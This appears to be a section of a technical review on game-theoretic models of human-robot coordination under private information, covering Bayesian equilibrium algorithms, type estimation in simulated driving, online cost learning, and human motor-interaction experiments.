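If the types are known, a computer can solve the last step of a task first and work backwards. With private types, the best action at the last step depends on what the agents believe by then. Those beliefs depend on what each type would have done earlier, which the computer hasn't worked out yet. Starting from the beginning doesn't work either, because what a type should do first depends on how its partner will respond later.

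*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) describes finding an equilibrium as one fixed-point problem, in which the strategies and beliefs for every step must be solved together. The problem grows quickly because a strategy has to cover every possible history. If two agents each choose among five actions, there are 25 possible histories after one step and almost ten million after five.

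Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs makes the game even harder to solve. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, the pursuit-evasion paper from August 2026, the regress makes it difficult even to write down a strategy, and the players also have a motive to signal, obscure and deceive. Researchers can split such a game into manageable steps if the players share some information, such as a public record of every move. According to the paper, there is no known general method for splitting up games without shared information.

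The paper's own method builds up the beliefs one layer at a time. One player starts by doing nothing, and the other finds its best response, which requires estimating only positions and speeds. The first player then finds a best response to that, which requires estimating the other's estimate as well. Each round adds a layer. In the simulations, the value of the game stopped changing after a few rounds, because the players could barely observe or influence the deeper layers.

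That helps a robot that can reason only a few levels deep, but this pursuer and evader know each other's objectives. If they didn't, each would need a separate chain of beliefs for every objective the other might have, plus a running estimate of which objective is correct. The paper calls this "significantly harder" and leaves it to future work. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) computes the beliefs and strategies together, again for two players with directly opposed objectives.

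Even the definition of the equilibrium isn't settled for every game. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) studies a game in which each player chooses when to stop and only one is fully informed. It reports finding no existing definition that fits this game and proposes one in which the state includes the uninformed player's belief.

### Fetching twice

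Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos made progress by looking for a simpler kind of equilibrium. In a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an agent's action depends only on its current type and on a public belief. The public belief gives the probabilities of both agents' types, as calculated by someone who has seen every action but neither type. An agent of a given type therefore behaves the same way after any two histories that lead to the same public belief.

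Their algorithm goes through the game twice. It first works backwards, and at each step finds what every type should do at every possible public belief. It then works forwards from the common prior, looking up the strategies, updating the belief after each action with Bayes' rule, and looking up the next strategies. In the backward pass, it has to solve

$$\sigma_i(\cdot\mid\theta_i)\in\arg\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,\sigma_j,\,b}\Big[R_i+V_i\big(F(b,\sigma,a),\,\theta_i\big)\Big]$$

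for every type of both agents. Here b is the public belief, $R_i$ is agent i's reward now, and $V_i$ is what it can expect later. F gives the new public belief after the actions a.

Ordinary maximization is not enough to find the strategy σ, because σ appears on both sides of the equation. Agent i chooses s, but the belief update F uses σ, the strategy everyone expects. If the agent secretly deviates from σ, it changes its action but not how its partner interprets that action.

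Vasal and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a public goods game that amounts to the fetch game played twice with two types of agent. A fetched part is again worth 1 to each agent. Going costs a low-cost agent 0.2 and a high-cost agent 1.2, and each agent is high-cost with probability 0.1.

In one equilibrium, the human never goes in the first round, and the robot goes only if it is low-cost. The robot therefore reveals its type and the human doesn't. The payoffs below are original calculations:

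| Robot's type | Goes in round one | Stays in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| High-cost | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

A low-cost robot could appear high-cost by staying, and a low-cost human would then fetch the second part. But nobody would fetch the first part, so the robot would lose more than it gained.

The same game has a mirror-image equilibrium in which the human reveals their type. It also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each low-cost agent goes with probability 0.74 in the first round, and an agent that stays is then high-cost with probability 0.30. (The formula that Vasal and colleagues print for this belief gives 0.13, but Bayes' rule gives 0.30, and only 0.30 supports the equilibrium.) In the equilibrium where the robot reveals its type, a low-cost human expects a payoff of 1.7 and a low-cost robot expects 1.6, so each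 agent would rather the other revealed its type. Solving the game exactly doesn't determine which of these equilibria the agents should play.

Vasal and colleagues also solved a version of the game with infinitely many rounds. When future rounds matter more, low-cost agents stay more often so that they look high-cost. Even so, in simulations with a discount factor of 0.95, both agents learned each other's types within a few rounds from almost every starting belief. A low-cost agent's average reward was between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. It could get at most 0.9 if two low-cost agents coordinated perfectly, and 0.81 if they chose independently.

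Chen and colleagues complain in their 2020 driving paper that only games with two agents and two steps have been solved this way. This slightly understates the progress, because the version with no final step has also been solved. But that version also has only two agents, two types and two actions, and nothing in it moves.

Larger games quickly become impractical to solve. With two actions, each type may always go, never go or sometimes go. These 3 cases per type give 81 combinations of cases for two agents with two types each, and 59,049 with five types each. The algorithm also needs a solution at every belief. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 121 public beliefs with two types each and about a million with five. For a robot arm, the algorithm would have to repeat all of this for every arm position.

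The method also requires that every agent sees every action and that the types are independent. After an action that no type should have taken, Vasal and colleagues update the belief only to account for any change in the type itself. They don't claim that structured equilibria are better or worse for the agents than the equilibria the method leaves out.

Earlier work couldn't guarantee that a structured equilibrium exists. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) proves that one does in games with a fixed last step. The proof first makes every type take every action with at least a small probability, so that Bayes' rule never divides by zero, and then lets that probability shrink to zero. This yields an equilibrium of the whole game, but it is less clear that the proof yields a solution at beliefs the game never reaches,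 which the backward pass also needs.

### One planner for two agents

The circularity disappears if both agents get the same reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game between a human and a robot. As in the assistance games mentioned earlier, only the human knows the reward weights.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how this game reduces to a problem for a single imaginary planner who doesn't know the weights. At each step, the planner chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human, which gives an action for every set of weights the human might have. The human takes the action listed for their own weights. The planner sees that action, updates its belief about the weights, and chooses again.

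Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state, here θ.

The planner knows how to interpret the human's action because it chose the rule that produced the action. Neither agent has a reason to depart from the best plan, since any change that raised one agent's reward would also raise the other's. The human will teach and the robot will learn to the extent that this improves the task, with no separate reward for either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies a version in which the human acts first at each step and the robot responds. Both know the prior, so the human can calculate what the robot will believe after each possible action and choose accordingly.

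Solving the planner's problem can still be slow. If the human has four actions and ten possible sets of weights, the planner must choose from over a million rules at each step. The solution also assumes that the human follows their half of a plan they have never seen.

This reduction still works when both agents are uncertain, because the planner can write a rule for each, but it fails when their rewards differ. In the fetch game, for example, a planner would want to send the agent with the lower cost, but agents with their own rewards would exaggerate their costs. The planner can therefore use only plans that every type of both agents would willingly follow, and checking this brings back the fixed-point problem. Vasal and colleagues borrow the public belief from research on teams, but say that the team methods can't find equilibria of games.

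### Guess the type, then plan

Most robots that learn a person's objective avoid solving for the fixed point. They first estimate the person's type from past actions, then choose the action that would be best if the estimate were known to be true. *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen et al.) compares two ways of making the estimate.

In a simulation, two cars approach an intersection without signs or lights, both starting at 18 metres per second. Every 0.05 seconds, each car chooses an acceleration between -5 (braking) and 10 metres per second squared. Its reward falls with the square of its acceleration, and falls steeply if the cars get too close. A car is either aggressive (type 1) or non-aggressive (type 5), and a non-aggressive car counts a larger area as too close.

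The cars share a common belief about both types. At the start, it gives each car a probability of 0.8 of being non-aggressive, or in other runs a probability of 0.8 of being aggressive. After each pair of actions $u_1$ and $u_2$ at state x, both cars update it with

$$p_k(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;\propto\;p(u_1\mid x;\theta_1,\theta_2)\;p(u_2\mid x;\theta_1,\theta_2)\;p_{k-1}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, where Q is the long-term reward the action would bring if both types were known, and λ, which the cars also estimate, measures how reliably the driver picks good actions. After each step, the cars mix a little of the original belief back in, so that one misleading observation can't leave the probability of any possibility stuck at zero.

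Car 1 can then estimate the other car's type in either of two ways:

$$\text{empathetic:}\quad(\hat\theta_1,\hat\theta_2)=\arg\max_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\,p_k(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

$$\text{non-empathetic:}\quad\tilde\theta_2=\arg\max_{\theta_2}\,p_k(\theta_2\mid\theta_1^*)$$

where $\theta_1^*$ is car 1's true type. A non-empathetic car keeps only the part of the common belief that agrees with what it knows about itself. In effect, it assumes that the other car knows this too. An empathetic car looks for the most likely pair of types, even if that pair is wrong about its own.

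An example with invented likelihoods shows the difference. Both cars are aggressive, but the common belief gives each a probability of 0.8 of being non-aggressive. The leading car coasts towards the junction instead of speeding up to get clear. An aggressive leader would do this 90% of the time ahead of a non-aggressive car and 40% of the time ahead of an aggressive one, which might not brake. A non-aggressive leader would coast 20% and 15% of the time. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the new common belief:

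| | Trailing car non-aggressive | Trailing car aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Leading car non-aggressive | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Leading car aggressive | 0.46 | 0.05 |

An empathetic trailing car picks the largest number, 0.46, and correctly concludes that the leader is aggressive. That entry wrongly assumes that the trailing car is non-aggressive, but the leader probably thinks so too. A non-empathetic trailing car looks only at the right-hand column, because it knows it is aggressive. There, 0.08 is larger than 0.05, so it wrongly concludes that the leader is non-aggressive. It reasons that even an aggressive leader would usually hurry ahead of an aggressive car, and overlooks that the leader doesn't know what kind of car is behind it.

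Other likelihoods can reverse the result. If a non-aggressive leader coasted 30% of the time ahead of a non-aggressive car and 5% of the time ahead of an aggressive one, the non-empathetic car would be right and the empathetic car wrong. A car's own type is useful evidence when the other car's behaviour actually depends on it.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, empathy raised the cars' total reward when the common belief was wrong about both, mostly because they collided less. This happened whether both cars were aggressive or both were non-aggressive. When the common belief was right, empathy made little difference. Empathetic cars tended to plan for the correct pair of types when they were behind, while non-empathetic cars never did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the leading car's actions reveal more about its type, since a leader that accelerates little probably doesn't mind a close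 pass.

The evidence for empathy is limited. The hypothesis was only that empathy would win from some set of starting positions, not from all of them or on average. Both cars always used the same estimator, so the simulations don't show whether a single empathetic robot would do better among non-empathetic humans. The cars also got their values of Q from neural networks trained on solved games. These values were off by about 12% to 16% on average, and were least accurate when two aggressive cars started level, where either could go first.

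Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither estimator leads to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The values of Q come from games with known types and don't depend on beliefs, so a car never brakes or speeds up to change the other car's beliefs. The belief update also treats every action as the choice of a car that knows both types, but the cars act on guesses, so the beliefs don't follow from the strategies the cars use.

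Empathetic cars also use empathy only to estimate, not to plan. The trailing car in the example has inferred that the leader thinks it is non-aggressive, but it still plans with the values for a game in which the leader knows it is aggressive. Both empathetic and non-empathetic cars plan for one type only, whereas Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination averages over possible types. In the one-push load example, a type 1 agent pushes 0.375 in equilibrium, but would push either 0.333 or 0.455 if it acted on a single guess about the other agent's type.

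### Estimating costs while the task runs

A person's effort cost can take more than two values. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) estimates a partner's cost weights on a continuous scale and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate.

Their method rests on two conditions that hold for an agent in equilibrium. Suppose a load is at distance x from its goal, and the human's running cost is $qx^2+u_h^2$. If the human's total future cost is $Px^2$, then

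$$u_h=-Px \qquad\text{and}\qquad qx^2+u_h^2+2Px\,\dot x=0.$$

The condition on the left gives the human's best push. The other requires the future cost to fall at the same rate as the human incurs it. Both are linear in the unknowns P and q, so each observation provides two equations for ordinary regression.

Say the load is 2 units from the goal, the human pushes with a force of 1, and the load moves at 1.5 units per second. The first condition gives P = 0.5, and the second then gives q = 0.5. If the load moves at 2 units per second because the robot is pushing harder, the same human push gives q = 0.75, since a person who pushes just as hard despite more help must care more about the error.

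The method does this for many weights at once, in systems with several dimensions and in non-linear ones. It fixes one effort weight, because doubling all of an agent's costs wouldn't change its behaviour. The current estimate of the weights is a normal distribution with mean m, and each new observation changes it to

$$m' = m + K\,(y-\Phi m).$$

The term in brackets measures how far the latest observation is from satisfying the equilibrium conditions under the current estimate. K is larger when the robot is less certain of that estimate. The robot needs only its previous estimate and the newest observation, so it can update many times a second.

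To predict what the partner will do, the robot draws possible weights from its estimate, simulates the task with each set, and finds the bounds that contain all the results. In one test, Bianchin and colleagues used 30 observations, or 0.3 seconds of data, and ran 10,000 simulations. With 99% confidence, at most 5.31% of any new simulations drawn from the same estimate would leave those bounds at any point in six seconds.

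That guarantee concerns futures drawn from the robot's own estimate, so it covers only how well 10,000 samples represent the robot's uncertainty. It doesn't extend to a human who isn't the kind of agent the model describes. The test was also favourable, because Bianchin and colleagues drew the true costs from the same distributions they gave the robot as its prior.

The method assumes that both agents already play a Nash equilibrium and that their costs stay fixed. If the human is still learning what the robot wants, the robot will treat the effects of that learning as part of the human's costs. The human's costs may also change, since in wrist experiments by Hafs and colleagues, people's estimated concern for accuracy fell when the robot helped more. All tests of the method so far are simulations. Bianchin and colleagues list objectives that change and trials with people as future work.

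### Two private targets and a language model

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* tests two-sided uncertainty in a small study with human participants, using the construction task with private target views. A person and a robot arm stack nine coloured pieces in a space four cells wide, deep and high. They succeed only if the structure matches both views, so they share a reward, and in principle a single imaginary planner could solve the game. In practice, the planner would have to consider a continuous range of beliefs and choose messages as well as moves.

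The robot uses a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, for the parts that are too hard to compute. For each target the person might have, the model predicts what the person would do, compares this with what they did, and gives the target a probability. It also proposes the robot's next goal and move and generates its dialogue with the person. An ordinary program then checks whether the move is physically possible and, if it isn't, returns it to the model with an explanation.

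Five graduate students worked with three robots: this one, one that used the same language model but didn't estimate the person's target, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Beforehand, they rated their trust in robots at 68.6 on average.

| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, estimates the target | 5.2 | 84.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Language model only | 6.4 | 81.1 | 5 of 5 |
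| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 | 1 of 5 |

The other four gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot out of frustration, so its 10.2 steps don't measure completion time. The gap between the two language-model robots is in the expected direction but is small for a sample of five people. The robot's belief in the correct target rose from 0.25 during the task, with only two updates each time.

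In simulation, the ranking was almost the reverse. Two reinforcement-learning agents finished all ten trials, averaging five steps per trial, while two language-model agents finished 60% and mixed pairs finished none. The reinforcement-learning agents had trained together and probably developed conventions that no other partner shared. The language-model robot did better with people than with a copy of itself, so the people may have done much of the coordinating.

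This robot estimates what the person wants but doesn't track what the person thinks the robot wants. In the paper's belief-update formula, the person's predicted moves even depend on the robot's own target, which the person can't see. The non-empathetic car makes the same assumption. The actual predictions from this robot's language model, however, leave out the robot's target. The mistake matters less with a shared reward than it would at the intersection, because the robot can say what it is trying to build.

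### When the human doesn't fit the model

All these methods choose among the explanations their designers have supplied. If no explanation fits, Bayes' rule will still favor the least bad one, and may assign it a very high probability. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot car that checks how well its model of the human fits and becomes more cautious when the fit is poor.

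The model is a Stackelberg game in which the human either leads or follows. The robot estimates the human's role and a number β, which measures how closely the human's driving matches the model. The probability that the human chooses a manoeuvre with reward R is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. The robot considers β values of 20, 1 and 0.1.

A separate safety program computes the positions from which a collision could become unavoidable, and overrides the robot's plan when the car reaches one. Such programs traditionally guard against anything the human could physically do, which leads to many needless interventions. This one ignores manoeuvres that the model gives a probability below 0.001.

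The robot's caution depends on its estimate of β. Suppose the human can yield or not, and yielding earns them one more unit of reward. If β is 20, the chance that they don't yield is about two in a billion. If β is 1, it is 27%. So the robot can stop guarding against a human who doesn't yield only if it is about 99.6% sure that β is 20 rather than 1. If the human then does something that was improbable under the model, the estimate of β drops, and the robot goes back to guarding against nearly everything.

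In simulated roundabouts, the results depended on the kind of human, as intended:

| Simulated human | Override rate, guarding against everything | Override rate, adaptive | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |

None of these runs ended in a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed β, so that the robot always trusted its model, the collision rate with humans who ignored the robot rose to 25, presumably a percentage. When they kept β but replaced the game with a model in which humans never react to the robot, the robot was safe but intervened almost as often as the traditional program. Each figure comes from 20 simulated encounters.

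They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive program would have flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the traditional one, but the drivers still entered positions it would have ruled out.

This robot infers the human's role and reliability, and takes the weights in the human's reward from earlier driving data. It doesn't model what the human believes about it. A driver who refuses to yield because they have misjudged the robot's type would lower β, just as a driver looking at their phone would. The robot would back off from both, though the first driver might have yielded if the robot had shown its intentions more clearly.

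## Do people behave as these equilibria predict?

In simple tasks repeated many times, people's movements settle fairly close to what equilibria predict. People seem to learn these movements from the forces they feel, with little reasoning about what their partner wants. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of people, and very little of it tests a Bayesian equilibrium.

### Two players or two hands

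Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a pushing task. In the original game, each of two prisoners either cooperates by saying the other is innocent or defects by incriminating the other. If both cooperate, each serves 3 years. If both defect, each serves 7. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10. Whatever one prisoner does, the other does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

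In the motor version, two people sat side by side and each pushed a robotic handle forward to touch a bar 15 cm wide. One end of the bar meant cooperating and the other end meant defecting, but nobody told the players this. The robots resisted like springs, with stiffness replacing years in prison. Positions between the ends gave intermediate stiffness. Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials. Eight other people played alone, with a handle in each hand.

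Everyone started at chance level. In the second half of each set, the pairs mostly defected and the people playing alone mostly cooperated.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be how far towards the defecting end a player touches the bar, from 0 to 1. Interpolating between the four prison sentences makes the stiffness of player 1's spring

$$K_1 = 3 - 3x_1 + 7x_2,$$

up to a constant scale. Moving towards the defecting end always softens a player's own spring by the same amount, wherever the partner is. It also stiffens the partner's spring by more than twice as much, but only the partner feels that. A person holding both handles feels both springs, and so has a reason to cooperate. The rule "move to where you feel less resistance" therefore produces both results.

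Braun and colleagues acknowledge that players of this game can find the equilibrium while ignoring their partner. So the experiment shows that people can reach a Nash equilibrium by feel, but not whether they form beliefs about a partner's objective. In ordinary versions of the dilemma, players who know the payoffs cooperate almost half the time. Players in the motor version may have defected more because they didn't know that their movements made anyone else work harder.

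Braun and colleagues' other game requires more coordination. Two people move a virtual mass to a target by pulling on handles, and the mass moves by the sum of their pulls. One player sees only its vertical position and the other only its horizontal position. If both pull along the diagonal, each hand has to move only 71% as far as it would if both pulled straight along their own axes. But the sideways part of a diagonal pull helps only the partner, so in the Nash equilibrium each player pulls straight.

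On average, pairs tended towards the straight pulls and people playing alone towards the diagonal, but individual games were often far from either solution. Braun and colleagues suggest that players may not have finished learning the payoffs. They mention that the theory of Bayesian games covers such incomplete information, but they compared the players only with equilibria that assume known payoffs.

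### Different aims, joined by a spring

A more demanding experiment gave both players private aims. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, had pairs of students move a handle from the same start to the same target, 10 cm away. Each player also had to pass through a via-point, a small circle on the way that only that player could see. One circle was low and early in the movement, and the other was high and late.

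A simulated spring pulled the players' hands together. They earned points for passing close to their own via-point and for staying close to their partner. They could ignore each other and pull against the spring, or find a path through both via-points. They couldn't see, hear or talk to each other.

The 15 pairs formed three groups of five. The touch-only group felt the spring and had no other information about their partner. The second group also saw an arrow showing the strength and direction of the spring's force. The third saw the partner's cursor. Each pair made 12 movements unconnected, then 120 in the connected phase, and finally 24 more without the spring. During the connected phase, the spring switched off in two of every 12 movements.

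Chackochan and Sanguineti measured the score, the average spring force, and how close each player came to the other's via-point. They also determined who was leading from the power of the spring force just before each via-point. A player leads when moving against the spring and follows when pulled along by it.

Every pair settled into a stable pattern. Pairs who could see each other's cursors learned faster and came closer to each other's via-points, while touch-only pairs did worst. The groups' average forces differed in the same direction, but the difference did not meet the strict significance threshold that Chackochan and Sanguineti set because they tested several measures.

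The touch-only pairs also kept distinct roles. At the later via-point, the player who needed to go there led and the other followed. Pairs with more information moved more nearly together. This difference between groups was significant at the later via-point (F(2,12) = 5.84, p = .016), but the similar trend at the earlier one was not.

To explain these patterns, Chackochan and Sanguineti modelled the players as two masses joined by a spring, with costs for missing the via-point, spring force and effort. They compared two solutions:

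- In the Nash equilibrium, each player knows the other's control law and allows for it. Both pass through each via-point at about the same time, with little force between them.
- In the "no-partner" solution, each player treats the partner's force as noise. Each heads for their own via-point, and the spring drags them past the other one, so they take turns leading and following.

Touch-only pairs resembled the no-partner solution, and pairs who could see each other's cursors came closest to the Nash equilibrium.

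The model's learning rule connects the solutions. After each movement, a player estimates the force the partner applied, then chooses the best response to that estimate for the next attempt. This is a simple form of fictitious play, in which players expect their partner to repeat past behaviour and respond accordingly. The estimate combines what the player sensed with a prior expectation centred on zero force. If the senses are unreliable, the estimate stays near zero, and the player acts almost as if the partner weren't there.

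Being ignored isn't always bad for a partner, though. In the one-push load example, if two type 1 agents each allow for only a fraction k of the other's push, each pushes 1/(2 + k). By an original calculation, two agents who ignore each other each push 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.222 in the Nash equilibrium. If each allows for half of the other's push, each pushes 0.4, which is the best joint solution, and has a loss of 0.20. With the spring, the players benefit from matching movements, so ignoring the partner is more harmful.

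The three groups differed in their information about the partner's movements. In all three, the partner's via-point was hidden, although repeated detours by the partner's cursor could hint at it. After the experiment, Chackochan and Sanguineti asked participants what they thought their partner had been doing and got no consistent answer. Some pairs had therefore come close to the game's Nash equilibrium without being able to describe its payoffs.

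So the Nash equilibrium describes these pairs' final behavior better than their initial behavior. Its usual justification assumes that each player knows the other's objective, but here about a hundred repetitions with the same partner had much the same effect as that knowledge. People who lift a table together only once don't get that practice, so we can infer less about them from the experiment. With only five pairs in each group, even the main findings are tentative.

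### Mistakes that cost little

People also depart from equilibrium in a systematic way. Bounded rationality is the idea that limited information, precision or thinking time prevents people from always choosing the best action. One common formula for it is

$$P(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}},$$

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and $p_0(a)$ is how likely the person is to choose it out of habit. As in the robot car's model of human drivers, a higher β means more precise choices, and at β = 0 the person just follows habit. If both players choose this way, and each one's expected payoffs allow for the other's mistakes, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

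In the lift-or-wait game, the formula turns the human's sharp threshold into a slope. These figures assume no habitual preference for either action:

| Chance the robot is ready | Payoff from lifting | Lifts in equilibrium | Lifts with β = 3 | Lifts with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Never | 18% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Always | 57% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Always | 89% | 67% |

People make mistakes most often near the threshold of two thirds, where a mistake lowers their payoff least. This is another reason for a robot not to interpret a single hesitation as a dislike of lifting.

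Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested the idea with three versions of the motor prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection was the only Nash equilibrium in each. Player 2's payoffs were the same in all three, but player 1 lost more by departing from the equilibrium in one version and less in another.

These changes would make no difference if people played the Nash equilibrium exactly, but player 1 defected more often when the penalty for departing from it was large and less often when the penalty was small (F(2,14) = 21.67, p < .001). Player 2's behaviour stayed the same. Both results match the quantal response equilibrium. Its fit improved when Lindig-León and colleagues estimated each player's habits from their opening moves, because player 1 tended to avoid the ends of the bar.

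The direction of the shift is good evidence because the theory predicted it in advance. It is less clear that limited precision caused the shift. The players had only 40 trials to learn each arrangement, and a difference of a few units of stiffness takes longer to notice than a large one. Simulated players who learned by trial and error also produced the same shift.

### Learning by feel

*Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) compared several ways people might learn such games. It used data from sixteen people who had played the motor prisoner's dilemma and sixteen new people who played two versions of matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Nobody told the players the payoffs, so they had to learn them from the resistance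 of their own handles.

A Q-learning player estimates how good each action is, adjusts the estimate after feeling the result, and favours actions with higher estimates. It needs no model of the partner. The version that fitted best also penalised departures from the player's previous or average position. Lindig-León and colleagues say this penalty could represent the effort of moving or of planning a new movement, and they also relate it to bounded rationality.

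In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.7, where 1 is full defection, the exact equilibrium. Most of their choices were on the defection side of the bar, but even late in a set, people had moved only part of the way to the equilibrium.

The lopsided version of matching pennies is a harder test because neither player has an action that is always best. The equilibrium averages were 0.8 for one player and 0.5 for the other, and the players ended close to both. In this kind of equilibrium, each player's average depends on the other's payoffs, which these players could neither see nor feel.

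In either version of matching pennies, many patterns of play have the average that equilibrium requires. Another learning method, policy gradients, also reached equilibria, but it chose the two ends of the bar much more often than people did. So the way people learn affects which equilibrium they reach. In the even version, people tended to repeat their own previous position, and their partner's previous position barely affected their next choice.

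This looks inconsistent with fictitious play, but the players in these games couldn't observe their partner's actions. Perhaps people predict a partner's actions when they can sense them, and otherwise just remember what felt easier.

### When two routes are equally good

Equilibrium selection is hard even for people who can sense each other well. In *Computational joint action*, De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024) repeated the via-point experiment with one circle directly above the other, halfway to the target. Pairs could now visit either circle first with the same effort, so there were two equally good Nash equilibria.

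Many of the 18 pairs never coordinated. Only 16 of the 36 players learned to pass near their partner's via-point. Some pairs kept switching between both players going for their own via-point first and both going for their partner's first. Others ignored each other throughout and put up with the extra force. An arrow showing the force made no significant difference, as 9 of 18 players learned with it and 7 of 18 without it.

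De Vicariis and colleagues also built a general model of how coordination develops. Each player predicts the partner's next action, chooses a response with some randomness that shrinks with practice, observes the result and updates the prediction. In a simulated Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a rabbit, which one can catch alone, and a stag, which takes both. A hunter's penalty is 5 for choosing the rabbit, 1 for sharing a stag and 10 for going for the stag alone.

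The simulated hunters settled on the stag only if they could observe each other well and also believed that their partner was predictable. The cost formula explains why the belief matters so much. If a hunter expects the partner to end up at the stag, but with variance P around that position, going for the stag has an expected cost of

$$1 + 2.25\,P.$$

By this calculation, the rabbit is the better choice whenever P exceeds about 1.8, even if the hunter's best guess is that the partner will cooperate. A hunter who thinks partners are erratic never becomes certain enough to choose the stag, no matter how well they see.

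The experiment with people complicates this account. De Vicariis and colleagues fitted the model to each player and found that those who learned to coordinate had better sensing, as expected, but also treated their partner as less predictable than the other players did. They gave more weight to what the partner had just done and less to what they already believed. Expecting a steady partner can help someone take a risk, but it can also keep them from noticing that the partner has changed route.

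### Private information and costly signals

The closest experimental test of a Bayesian equilibrium concerns signalling. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) had two people control a movement together, each controlling one dimension. One player, the sender, knew the location of a hidden target, which the other wanted to know. The sender could reveal it by moving in a particular way, but doing so lowered the sender's payoff.

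The theory predicts both separating and pooling equilibria, and Leibfried and colleagues observed both. Senders signalled less when signalling cost more and when the other player was less uncertain to begin with. Both findings agree with the earlier condition for when a robot should reveal its type. But only one player had private information, so the sender didn't need to infer anything about the receiver's type.

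People also signal without being given such a problem. In *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*, pairs coordinated less when it was harder to predict which target they would choose. Some pairs still coordinated because one player moved ahead and showed the other where to go.

### Two people guessing each other's costs

*Bounded rational game-theoretical modeling of human joint actions with incomplete information* (Wang, Shintre and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to two-sided uncertainty. Pairs of people used handles to move a virtual couch to a set position. Each person could push only at right angles to the couch, so neither could position it alone.

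In the model, neither player knows how the other weighs progress against effort. Each estimates the other's weights, solves for the resulting Nash equilibrium, and responds with some randomness. A search program finds the true weights, the estimated weights, and the precision of the responses that best reproduce each pair's movements.

The simulated movements were closer to the real ones when the model allowed for imprecise choices. A model that assumed perfectly rational players treated every clumsy push as a lack of interest in the goal, so it underestimated how much people cared about reaching it. But the more flexible model had an extra adjustable parameter for each player, which gives it an advantage in any comparison of fit.

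Both players are uncertain here, but like the non-empathetic cars at the intersection, each plans around a single guess about the partner, as if the partner already knew the player's own weights. The model is therefore not a Bayesian equilibrium. Two people might well reason this way, but the experiment doesn't compare this model with the Bayesian alternative.

Wang and colleagues also found that pairs finished closer to the goal when whoever moved first worked harder than the other (p = .003). In the via-point experiment, by contrast, roles were a sign that players lacked information. The difference may arise because two people who share a destination can follow whoever starts, whereas in the via-point task each person had their own point to reach.

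### Would people treat a robot the same way?

Human-robot experiments with private objectives on both sides appear to be rare. The construction task with five students is one, but there the person and the robot shared a reward. In other recent experiments, the two share a goal or the experimenter assigns the person's objective:

- *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) has a person and a robot carry a wooden stick to a designated position, and compares three programs for the robot.
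- In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), people repeatedly play a game with a learning machine. A circle on the screen shows their current cost, and their instructions are to keep it as small as possible.
- *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports the convergence in its title from three experiments, and repeats them with a different kind of cost function.

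These experiments suggest that people can adapt to a machine much as they adapt to each other. This is unsurprising, at least when they learn from force alone. The players in the motor prisoner's dilemma couldn't see their partner's hand or feel their partner's handle, so a robot that produced the same forces would have given them the same evidence.

However, a robot may adapt much faster than a person. In the one-push example, suppose both agents are type 1 and the person learns by trying different pushes and keeping the one with the lowest cost. If the robot changes slowly, the person learns the best response to its current push, and both move gradually towards the Nash equilibrium, where each pushes 0.333. If the robot fully adjusts to each new push before the person judges the result, the person learns that pushing less makes the robot push more. The person then has the advantage the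 robot had earlier, when the person saw its push before choosing their own, and ends up pushing 0.2 while the robot pushes 0.4.

Both times, the person has learned in the same way and knows nothing about the robot's objective. Two people who learn at similar speeds would rarely run into this difference, so experiments with human pairs can't show how large it is in practice.

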